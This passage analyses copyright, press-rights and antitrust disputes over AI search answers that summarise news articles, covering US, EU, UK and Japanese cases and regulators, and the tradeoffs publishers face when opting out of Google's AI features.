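In *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, Cohere asked the judge to remove the summaries from the copyright claim. It did not challenge the claims about training, grounding copies or word-for-word output (News/Media Alliance, *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*). Judge Colleen McMahon refused the request on November 13, 2025 (McMahon, 2025). She agreed that Cohere could republish the facts in the articles, so she compared only the original elements of the publishers' presentation.

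The publishers submitted 75 examples. They said 50 included verbatim copying and the other 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. In one, an investigator typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", and Command allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. Cohere cited *Nihon* to argue that copying about 20% of an article is generally safe. McMahon replied that the *Nihon* court had expressly declined to set a percentage, because infringement depends on what the defendant takes as well as how much.

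Given these examples, Judge McMahon had little reason to decide the harder question of whether a clean paraphrase infringes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a law blog's analysis, calls Cohere's argument "almost frivolous" in light of the examples and suggests that Cohere may have had cleaner summaries in mind. The ruling therefore lets a jury consider summaries that borrow an article's phrasing and organisation, but it doesn't establish that a clean paraphrase infringes.

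The blog also says the examples will probably carry less weight at trial, because the publishers' investigators produced all of them. If ordinary users rarely get such answers, the investigators' results are weaker evidence of what the product does. McMahon accepted the examples at this early stage, partly because outsiders can't see what other people ask Command. The case was still before her at the end of August 2026, when ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 US copyright suits against AI companies.

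### Summaries in the OpenAI and Microsoft cases

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other newspapers, authors and the publisher Ziff Davis brought similar suits, and Judge Sidney Stein now handles the cases together in Manhattan. Most of the argument has been about training, but the *Times* also complained about search-like answers. It said Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave people long extracts from its articles, as well as product recommendations from its review site, Wirecutter, without the links that earn Wirecutter a commission.

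Stein has ruled differently on summaries of news and of novels. In April 2025 he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, over abridged versions of its articles, finding that they differed too much from the originals in style, length and sentence structure. In October 2025 he let a group of authors continue with a claim about summaries of their books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's output substantially similar to their work. One example was a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*.

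Naraghi, in *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims*, sees the same logic in the authors' case and in Cohere, because a summary can copy a writer's "selection and arrangement" of material. This is partly true, but Martin invented his plot and characters, so retelling the plot takes something he created, whereas a journalist who reports a council vote did not create the vote. The dismissal of the newsroom's claim is therefore a better guide to AI Overviews than the ruling on novels.

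In a December ruling on Ziff Davis's complaint in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), the judge dismissed two claims and part of a third but let three others continue. One of the failed claims accused OpenAI of breaking through a technical barrier when its crawlers ignored robots.txt. Stein thought robots.txt wasn't such a barrier because it is only a request to stay away and doesn't block crawlers. Ziff Davis can still argue that the copying itself was infringement.

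The case has since moved towards a decision on fair use. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft asked for a judgment that it could lawfully train the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news. The US Justice Department sided with the AI companies on training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Both filings date from September 2026, and Stein had not ruled by early December. If he rules only on training, the claims about answers will remain.

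### Perplexity and the question of who makes the copy

Perplexity sells an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply with links. The whole product depends on drawing answers from the pages it retrieves, so the suits against Perplexity are the closest US copyright cases to the dispute over AI Overviews.

Dow Jones and the *New York Post* were the first to sue Perplexity, in October 2024, and quoted its invitation to "skip the links". Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused in August 2025 to dismiss the case or move it out of New York, but that ruling concerned jurisdiction. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued in September 2025. The *Chicago Tribune* and the *New York Times* followed in December, the *Times* after 18 months of failed licensing talks, according to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*. CNN has also sued.

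Perplexity's main early defence is that its users make the copies. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) describes a February 27, 2026 motion in which the company denied "any volitional conduct" and blamed prompts that the newspapers had written for use in the lawsuit. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that the company used a similar argument against CNN.

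The argument comes from a rule that direct infringement requires some act of will by the defendant. In *Cartoon Network*, the cable company let customers record programmes on its servers, and the court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. The company was in a similar position to the owner of a photocopier that a stranger uses to copy a book.

Perplexity does much more than the cable company did. A television viewer chose a programme and received it, whereas someone who asks Perplexity about a ferry doesn't choose an article and may not know that one exists. Perplexity finds the page, copies it and writes the reply. The defence makes more sense if an investigator pastes in the first paragraph of an article and asks for the next, but it still doesn't cover the copy Perplexity made for grounding.

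Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, so Reddit has sued on other grounds. It accuses SerpApi, a company that collects search results, of illegally scraping its content to sell to Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge let most of the suit continue in summer 2026. Reddit's claims concern how the companies got past technical barriers, so a win for Reddit would do little to settle whether AI summaries infringe copyright. There is no publicly known ruling on whether a Perplexity summary infringes.

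### The missing suit over AI Overviews

No publicly known US copyright suit targets AI Overviews themselves. The largest copyright case against Google is about AI training. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims about ten of Google's AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. The ten did not include Gemini, Google's main model.

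Publishers haven't said why they chose antitrust law over copyright for AI Overviews, but there are three likely reasons. An overview usually takes a little from each of several pages, so it is hard to prove substantial similarity to any one of them. Google also copied those pages into its index with the publishers' consent, at least for ordinary search. And an antitrust plaintiff can sue over lost traffic without finding answers that copy its sentences. AI Overviews are still not exempt from copyright law, and a publisher with 75 overviews as close to its articles as Command's answers were would have a serious claim.

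### Do lost visits count against fair use?

If a publisher proves copying, a US defendant can still win on fair use. The dispute is likely to depend on the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the use on the market for the work. Courts ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant does, so a small loss from one answer can matter.

Publishers claim harm in two markets, advertising to visitors and licences for grounding.

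AI companies reply, with support from the Google Books ruling, that the only harm that matters under copyright law is harm from replacing an author's protected expression. In the ferry example, the newspaper loses money when people read the facts-only summary instead of the article, but it has no copyright in those facts.

The close summary is a harder case, because a court would have to separate the loss caused by the facts from any loss caused by the jokes and phrasing. The click experiment by Agarwal and Sen doesn't help separate the two, because it didn't compare overviews that copied wording with overviews that didn't. If both kinds reduced visits to publishers' sites equally, that would suggest that readers came for the information and that the borrowed wording did little extra harm.

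Publishers have a better argument if the infringement is the copy of an article that Google makes to ground its answer. Google could not summarise a ferry vote the day after it happened without obtaining someone's report of it. On this view, all the lost visits follow from a copy that needed permission, even if the answer uses none of the report's wording.

Google's best precedent against this is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, copied Sega's programs to study them, then used the unprotected technical information it found to make its own games for Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use, even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's, because Accolade had no other way to reach the unprotected parts. A search company could similarly argue that it copies an article only to extract the facts. But Accolade copied each program once and then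 wrote new games, whereas a search company copies articles continuously to answer the questions those articles answer.

The U.S. Copyright Office leaned towards the publishers in its May 2025 report on AI training. It thought grounding was less likely to be transformative when the system summarises the works it retrieves, such as news articles, instead of linking to them. Courts don't have to follow the Office's view. In the Cohere case, McMahon accepted diverted traffic as a relevant harm, but she was discussing Cohere's use of the publishers' trademarks, and fair use wasn't before her.

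### The training rulings of June 2025

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. Both cases were about books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies, and the company later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. The authors had argued that the model would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition for authors.

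Judge Vince Chhabria took that argument much more seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought a model able to produce endless competing works could badly dilute the market for the books it was trained on. Meta still won, because the 13 authors who sued had produced almost no evidence of such harm. In *AI Copyright* (2026), law professor Contreras describes the ruling as meaning that training is usually not fair use but that the authors lost because of "poor lawyering."

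Neither judge had to consider an answer that replaced one of the plaintiffs' works. The authors in *Bartz* didn't allege that users ever saw infringing text, and Alsup wrote that they would have had a different case if users had. Meta's model could not be made to produce more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. AI search is nearly the opposite situation, because the search company gives its model a current article and asks for the relevant content. The rulings may protect the training of the model behind AI Overviews, but they offer very little guidance on grounding.

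Chhabria's reasoning could still help publishers. He put market harm at the centre of fair use and was willing to count indirect harm from works that merely compete with the original. An AI answer about a particular article is a more direct substitute for it than a new novel is for another in the same genre. However, he was discussing competition between creative works, and he didn't hold that a publisher may claim for the loss of readers who wanted only facts.

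### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use went against the AI company, Ross Intelligence. Ross was a startup that built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each court decision. Ross's contractor used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with good and bad answers taken from court decisions. Ross's system learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

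In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on September 29 that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. It upheld a finding that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used its material for a very similar purpose.

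The ruling against Ross helps publishers most when an AI company copies their pages but doesn't show those copies to users. Ross's customers got passages from court decisions, which nobody owns, and never saw a headnote. Ross still lost because it had used protected text to build a substitute. By analogy, a publisher could argue that copying its pages to produce AI answers can infringe even if the answers contain none of its protected text.

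Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) draws a similar lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, thinks the court was wrong about merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The rule also matters for news, because there are only a few ways to write that a council voted 6–3 for a bridge.

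But Ross's system did not generate text, and the court emphasised this, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the generative AI suits, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly. Google would also argue that it runs a search engine, not a newspaper, although publishers would reply that an overview competes with the article it summarises.

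The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The main suits over AI answers are in New York, where judges must follow Second Circuit rulings, including *Google Books*, *TVEyes* and *Nihon*.

### The dolphin case in the EU

The EU's first case on generative AI and press content arose from a free article about a singer called Kozsó who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, published it in July 2023. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. The reply gave the measurements of a planned pool and critics' opinions of it, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

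Like Company sued Google Ireland under the press publishers' right and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice in April 2025. In two of them, it asked whether training involves copying that the press publishers' right covers, and whether the EU's exception for text and data mining permits that copying. The exception lets people copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. In the other two, the court asked whether a chatbot's answer can reproduce a press article or make it available to the public.

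On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and he didn't consider training an "online use" of them. He still gave his views on those questions, some of them provisional, and thought that the mining exception generally allows training.

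*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises the Advocate General's test for grounding, where a chatbot retrieves pages and bases its answer on them. Under this test, the retrieved copy can infringe copyright if the chatbot obtained it unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. The answer can infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression recognisably, and to such an extent that the reader no longer needs the original, but not if it only relates the facts.

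The facts-only summary of the ferry report would pass this test, and the close summary might well fail it. Unlike the American test, this one depends directly on whether the reader still needs the article, which could help or hurt publishers. An answer that copied two paragraphs of a long investigation word for word might pass the test because it left plenty to read, even though the directive exempts only "very short extracts". The judges may have to explain how the two standards fit together.

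Szpunar was firmer that the company providing the chatbot is liable if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective steps against it. Perplexity's argument that users cause the copying would probably fail under this rule. Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to grounding by leaving their articles open to everyone. In a Belgian case two weeks later, he reasoned similarly that an online service needs the publisher's authorisation to reuse an article already on the web, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

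Szpunar's opinion was only partly a defeat for Google, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treated it as one. The opinion favoured Google on training and clearly stated that facts are free to use. Szpunar also thought Like Company's dolphin example probably didn't meet his test. It is a poor example of copying because much of the answer was invented.

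Scholars disagree about whether the press publishers' right should cover paraphrase. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Guadamuz et al., 2026), written with funding from Google, argued before the opinion was issued that paraphrased summaries fall outside the right. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects instead to the opinion's assumptions about the market. He counts 34, 18 of them without a source, and says that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with Google, which is the central assumption. If he is right, a publisher could have a valid legal claim and still accept a price of zero, as German publishers did in 2014.

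The judges aren't bound by the opinion, although they often follow such advice. At the hearing in March 2026, one of them pressed Google on whether its models might reproduce text they had memorised. Hong, of Courthouse News, reports that Google's lawyer could not rule it out completely but said there was no evidence of it in this case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, Like Company's submissions at the hearing also covered AI Overviews and AI Mode. A judgment could therefore affect Google Search as well as the chatbot. The court was still deliberating in early December 2026. The Hungarian court will apply the eventual judgment to Like Company's claim, and courts across the EU will have to follow it in similar cases.

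### Whose words are they?

A German court has held Google liable for its AI Overviews in a preliminary ruling, though the case concerned false statements rather than copyright (Belanger, 2026, *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*). The overviews had wrongly connected two publishers with scams and other dubious business practices.

Search engines have usually avoided liability for the content of their results because other people wrote it. If someone calls a company a fraud on a web page, the company normally has to pursue the author first, and Google may only have to remove the link after a complaint. An AI Overview can contain an accusation that appears on none of the pages it cites. If the overview is Google's own statement, Google can't blame its sources or rely on having linked to them.

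The same reasoning helps publishers with part of a copyright case. A company that is responsible for writing an answer will struggle to argue that the user or an automatic process made any copy in it. The reasoning also makes an AI Overview look less like a featured snippet.

Treating an AI overview as Google's own words could make it harder for publishers to show that it is similar to their pages, because an overview copies less of their wording when more of it is Google's. Google could accept responsibility for the text and still argue that it took only facts, just as a newspaper that rewrites a competitor's scoop is responsible for its own errors but owes the competitor nothing for the facts.

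### The Japanese newspapers

Three of Japan's largest newspaper companies sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* alleged that Perplexity had copied about 119,000 of its articles between February and June that year, and asked for roughly ¥2.2 billion. It said that people who read the answers no longer visited its site, and that this reduced its advertising income. Nikkei and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued together later that month and asked for ¥2.2 billion each. They also complained that Perplexity had attributed false information to their articles.

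Japan has no general fair use defence, but its copyright law is unusually permissive about AI training. Companies may copy works for data analysis unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A separate provision lets search services show small parts of a work along with their results. The Tokyo court may therefore have to decide whether an answer written from an article is still a minor use accompanying a search or has become the main thing users are looking for. No judgment in either suit is publicly known.

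## Whether publishers can refuse AI answers and stay in search

Since August 31, 2026, publishers anywhere have been able to take their sites out of Google's AI answers and keep their ordinary search listings. Few seem to have done so. If a publisher opts out, Google still shows an AI answer above its listing, written from other sites' pages, so the publisher loses its links in the answer but still competes with it. The UK's competition authority required Google to offer this choice. A US judge had earlier refused to order Google to offer one, and the European Commission is asking publishers whether they can realistically use it.

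### What each setting costs

Four settings matter to a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of Google's AI.

| Setting | Effect on AI answers in Search | Cost in ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Search Console switch | Removes the whole site | None, according to Google |
| `nosnippet` tag | Keeps a page's text out | The page loses its extract |
| Blocking Googlebot | Keeps the site's text out | Pages lose their extracts and may disappear |
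| Google-Extended | Stops training, but not grounding | None |

News sites may lose more from the switch than the table suggests. Google often shows Top Stories, a row of links to recent articles, and has begun to put the whole row inside some AI Overviews, according to *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (Shehata, 2026). Shehata runs NewzDash, which sells search tracking to publishers. Among the trending-news results with Top Stories that NewzDash tracked, 15.5% in the US and about 17.5% in the UK had the row inside an overview. Those pages had no second row.

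Shehata expects sites that use the switch to drop out of those rows. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* notes that Google hasn't confirmed this and that NewzDash hasn't published its sample sizes. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that refuses AI answers would also lose a prominent link, unrelated to AI, on searches where people want news.

The switch also covers AI features in Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. A publisher can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode, or the other way round. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, which represents UK magazines, objected to this bundling (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*).

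### How Google came to offer the switch

In July 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska, who studies AI and the news industry at Columbia University, said publishers were "kind of in a bind" because they couldn't leave AI Overviews without leaving Google (Michigan Public, *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search*, 2025). A Google spokesperson told Digiday that using the snippet controls doesn't make a site disappear from Search. That was true, but publishers that used them to avoid AI Overviews also had to give up their ordinary search extracts.

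In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in the government's monopoly case that Google's search division could train its AI on pages even if their owners had opted out through Google-Extended. A document shown in court indicated that removing opted-out pages had cut one set of training text from 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments) to 80 billion.

Google's position changed after the UK's CMA proposed new rules on January 28, 2026. That day, Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* said the company was "exploring" an opt-out for AI features in Search, and warned that new controls must not make Search fragmented or confusing for users. By March 18, Google was "developing" one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026). Google began testing the opt-out on June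 3, the day the CMA imposed its final requirement, and started acting on sites' choices two weeks later.

The UK rule covers only AI answers shown to people in the UK, but Google offered the switch worldwide. One global system may be cheaper to run than a separate British one. Google also had a reason to show the European Commission that publishers have a choice.

PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that a site stays in the AI features unless its owner changes the setting. The default matters more for small publishers, which may never open the settings page, than for large ones, which employ people to manage their search traffic.

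### What happened when one site left

The best measurement so far comes from a single site. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) describes switching the AI features off for 28 days and then back on. The site disappeared from AI answers within an hour of switching them off, but it still ranked first in the ordinary results for an example search. It had been appearing in AI answers 500 to 1,000 times a day, about a tenth of all its appearances in Google.

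Google didn't report clicks from AI answers separately at the time, so Shepard estimated them by comparing total clicks with the features on and off. People clicked on about 0.9% of the site's appearances in AI answers (plausible range 0.7% to 1.1%), compared with 0.4% of its appearances overall. Of every 1,000 appearances, 100 would be in AI answers and bring 0.9 clicks, out of about 4 in total. That is roughly a fifth of the site's search visitors, and Shepard's more exact figure is 21%.

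Shepard also found that ordinary listings got about 2.3% more clicks while the site was in the AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. The site's AI links brought only five to nine clicks a day by these figures, and the extra clicks on ordinary listings come to less than one a day. This second finding is weak because small changes in what people searched for that month could account for so few clicks.

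Shepard, who had worked to get the site cited in AI answers, warns against applying the numbers to other sites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks, so an average publisher would probably lose less. But Shepard's test shows why publishers hesitate to leave AI answers. A site that leaves can lose visitors who came through the answers, and it doesn't recover the visitors it had already lost to them.

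Many publishers wanted to know how many visitors were at stake before they tried the switch. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that count how often a site appears in AI answers but do not include clicks. "Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that autumn. Abu-Fadel reports that *The Economist*'s team hadn't tested the switch either. Carly Steven of the *Daily Mail* said it still mattered to be where users are.

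Google added clicks and click rates to the reports at the start of December (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*). Publishers can now estimate the clicks they would lose by opting out, but not the visits that AI answers prevent.

Many publishers used Google-Extended to refuse AI training when doing so didn't affect their search listings, but they are wary of refusing AI answers. Staying in AI answers therefore doesn't show that they are content with the terms.

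### Why Judge Mehta would not order an opt-out

The US government sought a separate AI opt-out for publishers before the UK did. After winning its monopoly case against Google, it asked Judge Mehta to make the company let websites refuse AI uses without leaving Search. Publishers were hopeful before the decision, and Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Digiday that a ruling could force Google to separate the two services right away.

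In September 2025, Mehta refused to issue the order for two reasons. The first was that it had too little to do with what Google had done wrong. A US antitrust court may stop the unlawful conduct, take away what the company gained from it and reopen the market to competitors. The trial was about Google's default deals, and the government hadn't tried to prove that Google's terms for publishers were unlawful.

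The two are still plausibly linked. If the default deals kept other search engines small, publishers had fewer places to go and had to accept whatever Google asked. An opt-out would relieve one of the consequences. But each step needed proof. Mehta's second reason was that the government had not called any publisher as a witness, so he had no evidence of how the existing controls affected publishers or what an order would change.

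The judge would also have had to design the opt-out, including whether it applied to sites or single pages, whether it covered training, and what Google must do about models it had already trained. The CMA later spent months consulting publishers and Google on those questions.

Mehta refused to order an opt-out because the government had not established a basis for one in a case about a different issue. He did not decide whether an opt-out would be a good idea or whether Google's terms are lawful. He did order Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which could help publishers in the long run if it produces a search engine they can turn to instead.

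### The UK's conduct requirement

Under a 2024 act, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then write proportionate rules for it, without proving that the company broke any law. It designated Google in general search on October 10, 2025. The CMA decided that publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their pages, information about that use, and assurance that Google would credit them properly.

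The final requirement was stricter than the January proposal on control and weaker on accuracy.

| Subject | January 2026 proposal | June 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in Search | An opt-out, with page-level choice only in the explanatory notes | An opt-out for directories and single pages, written into the requirement itself |
| Training the AI behind search answers | Not covered | Covered, but Google need not remove content already in a model |
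| Training and grounding outside Search | Covered | Covered |
| Credit to sources | "Sufficient" attribution | Clear and accurate attribution, with a way to reach the source |
| Accuracy of AI answers | Google would publish measurements | Google explains how it checks accuracy |
| Retaliation outside the UK | No specific rule | Forbidden |

Google may not lower a site's ranking or display the site differently in ordinary results because it opted out of AI answers. The rule protects publishers in any country, but only for AI answers shown to people in the UK. Google had until December 3, 2026 to comply with most of the rule and has three more months to introduce page-level controls, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

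Many of the publishers that responded, including the BBC, the *Guardian*'s owner and DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, asked the CMA to instead make Google use one crawler for search and another for AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler in robots.txt, as it already can with several AI companies' crawlers, and see from its own server records which crawler had visited. Google called this an extreme structural remedy, and Microsoft also thought it disproportionate.

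The CMA considered separate crawlers about as effective as better controls, but more expensive. Googlebot made about half of all web crawler visits in May 2025, so a second crawler that repeated much of its work would add costs for Google and millions of sites. The CMA also argued that a second crawler wouldn't prove what Google did with the copies the first one collected, so someone would still have to inspect Google's systems.

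That argument is sound for training, which outsiders can't observe under either system. For grounding, a publisher can check whether the switch works by searching for topics it covers, as Shepard did. The publishers' argument about incentives is stronger. With two crawlers, Google would have to persuade sites to admit the AI one, while the switch keeps sites in AI answers until they opt out. For this reason, some publishers asked the CMA to require their consent in advance, but it kept the opt-out.

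Google also objected to page-level controls. It said they would require constant recrawling and make its answers inconsistent, and that user feedback already helped it fix systematic errors. Two publishers replied that Google could add a tag like the ones it already offers. The CMA found no evidence that more crawling would be necessary, and Google accepted that it could build the control in nine months.

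This control could be more useful than the site-wide switch. A newspaper could withhold an exclusive investigation from AI answers but leave in its match reports, which cover information available on many other sites. The CMA expects more publishers to opt out if they don't have to treat all their pages alike.

Google argued that letting publishers refuse training would allow them to stay in grounding and get traffic while refusing the training that makes the product possible. Publishers argued that Google could otherwise get around a refusal of grounding by fine-tuning its models (training them further) on the same articles. The publishers' worry is more realistic for guides and reference pages than for news, because last month's training can't cover this morning's events. The CMA added training to the requirement, but it didn't make Google offer separate controls for each use outside Search.

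Google may still use open-source datasets, even if they contain copies of pages whose owners have opted out, and publishers identified this as a possible loophole. The CMA reasoned that Google's position in search gives it no advantage here, because anyone can use such datasets. But it forbade Google from getting around an opt-out by acquiring the content through other sources, such as by paying a third party to crawl the site.

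Google complained that the rules could restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals. The CMA answered that it was concerned about Google's power in search, which those rivals don't have. That is a good reason to treat Google differently on terms tied to a search listing, but a weaker reason for disclosure rules about how AI works. The CMA did let Google withhold trade secrets, and it dropped the accuracy measurements.

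The CMA put off the question of payment, although DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had asked it to speed up work on fair terms. In its press release, the CMA said the opt-out would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". It will monitor whether that happens, and may bring forward further measures if it doesn't.

### The European Commission's investigation

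The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Google, case AT.40983, on December 9, 2025. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment and without letting them refuse and stay in Search. It is also examining whether Google disadvantages rival AI developers by giving itself privileged access to content. For example, people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use the videos, including for AI training, while YouTube's rules stop other AI developers from doing the same.

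The first concern has no close equivalent in US antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that merely having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is not unlawful. A lawful US monopolist may therefore demand terms very favorable to itself, as long as it doesn't unlawfully shut out competitors.

Article 102 of the EU treaty also covers exploitation, and its examples of abuse include "directly or indirectly imposing" unfair prices or other unfair trading conditions. The Commission therefore doesn't need to prove the kind of agreement that was missing from Chegg's and Penske's claims. It can ask whether Google used its position to impose a condition that publishers would not have accepted from a search engine with strong competitors.

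*BRT v. SABAM* (1974) suggests how that might work. SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters, required them to assign it very broad rights. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant society may abuse its position if it imposes obligations that are not absolutely necessary for its purpose and that unfairly restrict members' freedom to use their copyright.

Google needs to copy pages and show short extracts to run a search engine. It didn't need to use those pages in AI answers, since it ran Search for more than 20 years without such answers. The switch makes this harder for Google to dispute, because it now runs Search while leaving sites that object out of its AI answers. Google could reply that people now expect a search engine to give AI answers, and that publishers get a fair deal by accepting them in return for free visits. The Commission would then have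 to judge whether a deal with no price is fair, which is much harder than showing that a condition was unnecessary.

Publishers have tried to supply evidence for this in complaints to the Commission. An alliance of independent publishers filed one in mid-2025. The European Publishers Council, which represents the heads of large media groups, filed another in February 2026, alleging that Google takes publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without their consent or fair payment. The council had also told the CMA that it favoured separate crawlers, although it recognised that well-designed controls could help.

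After Google introduced the opt-out switch, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it in July 2026, with answers due by August 28. The Commission asked whether they planned to opt out and what would make them do so, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. It also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one experience. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) was the first widely circulated report of the questionnaire.

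Publishers' answers could affect both the finding and the remedy. If publishers say they can't afford to use the switch, the Commission could decide the terms are still unfair. If they say they would use it once they have better data, Google could argue the problem is nearly solved. The switch also can't undo earlier conduct. AI Overviews reached Germany and Italy in March 2025, so publishers there spent about 17 months without a way to refuse them while keeping their ordinary extracts.

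Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode late in France, on July 22, 2026, nearly six weeks before it finished rolling out the switch worldwide. On October 29, five French organisations announced a complaint to the Commission. They represent magazines, trade titles, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to take part in a case before the European competition authority.

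The groups object that Google uses their articles to write answers that may replace visits to their sites, "without any transparency or effective control". They complained two months after the switch became available everywhere, so they evidently don't consider it effective. They haven't published the complaint or any traffic figures, and they don't name any member companies in their statement. The Commission can see from the coalition's breadth that many kinds of publisher are unhappy, but it can't work out their losses from that.

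The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and EU law sets no deadline for it. The Commission could accept binding commitments from Google, order changes, or fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

A separate decision on Google Search in July 2026, under the EU's Digital Markets Act, did not cover AI Overviews. The act gives the largest platforms specific duties, such as not ranking their own services above similar ones from competitors. None of these duties deals specifically with using publishers' articles to write an AI answer. The Commission can enforce them without proving an abuse, which is faster, but for unfair AI terms it has turned to Article 102, a broader rule that takes longer to apply.

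Japan's Fair Trade Commission also began a fact-finding survey of AI search and news in December 2025, rather than a case against one company. Japanese law forbids companies to abuse a "superior bargaining position", which a company can hold without a monopoly if its trading partners depend on it. Publishers could therefore have a claim there without proving that a search company has a dominant market share.

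### Can one publisher's refusal make a difference?

Even a perfectly reliable opt-out leaves the AI answer on the page. It changes only which sites can appear in the answer, as Search Engine Land pointed out when the switch came out. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Two film magazines would each get 100 visits from a set of searches if Google showed no AI Overviews. With overviews, each gets 60, with 55 from ordinary links and 5 from links in the overview. These figures match Agarwal and Sen's findings of a 40% fall in clicks and an 8% share for the overview's own links.

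| Who supplies the overview | Visits to magazine A | Visits to magazine B |
|---|---|---|
| Both magazines | 60 | 60 |
| Only magazine B | 55 | 65 |
| Neither, but a fan site does | 55 | 55 |
| Nobody, so no overview appears | 100 | 100 |

If Magazine A alone refuses AI answers, it loses 5 visits, and B may pick them up. If both refuse but a fan site does not, both are worse off than before. They regain their 100 visits only if every usable source refuses, and many websites cover the same films. German publishers faced the same difficulty when they refused free snippets in 2014.

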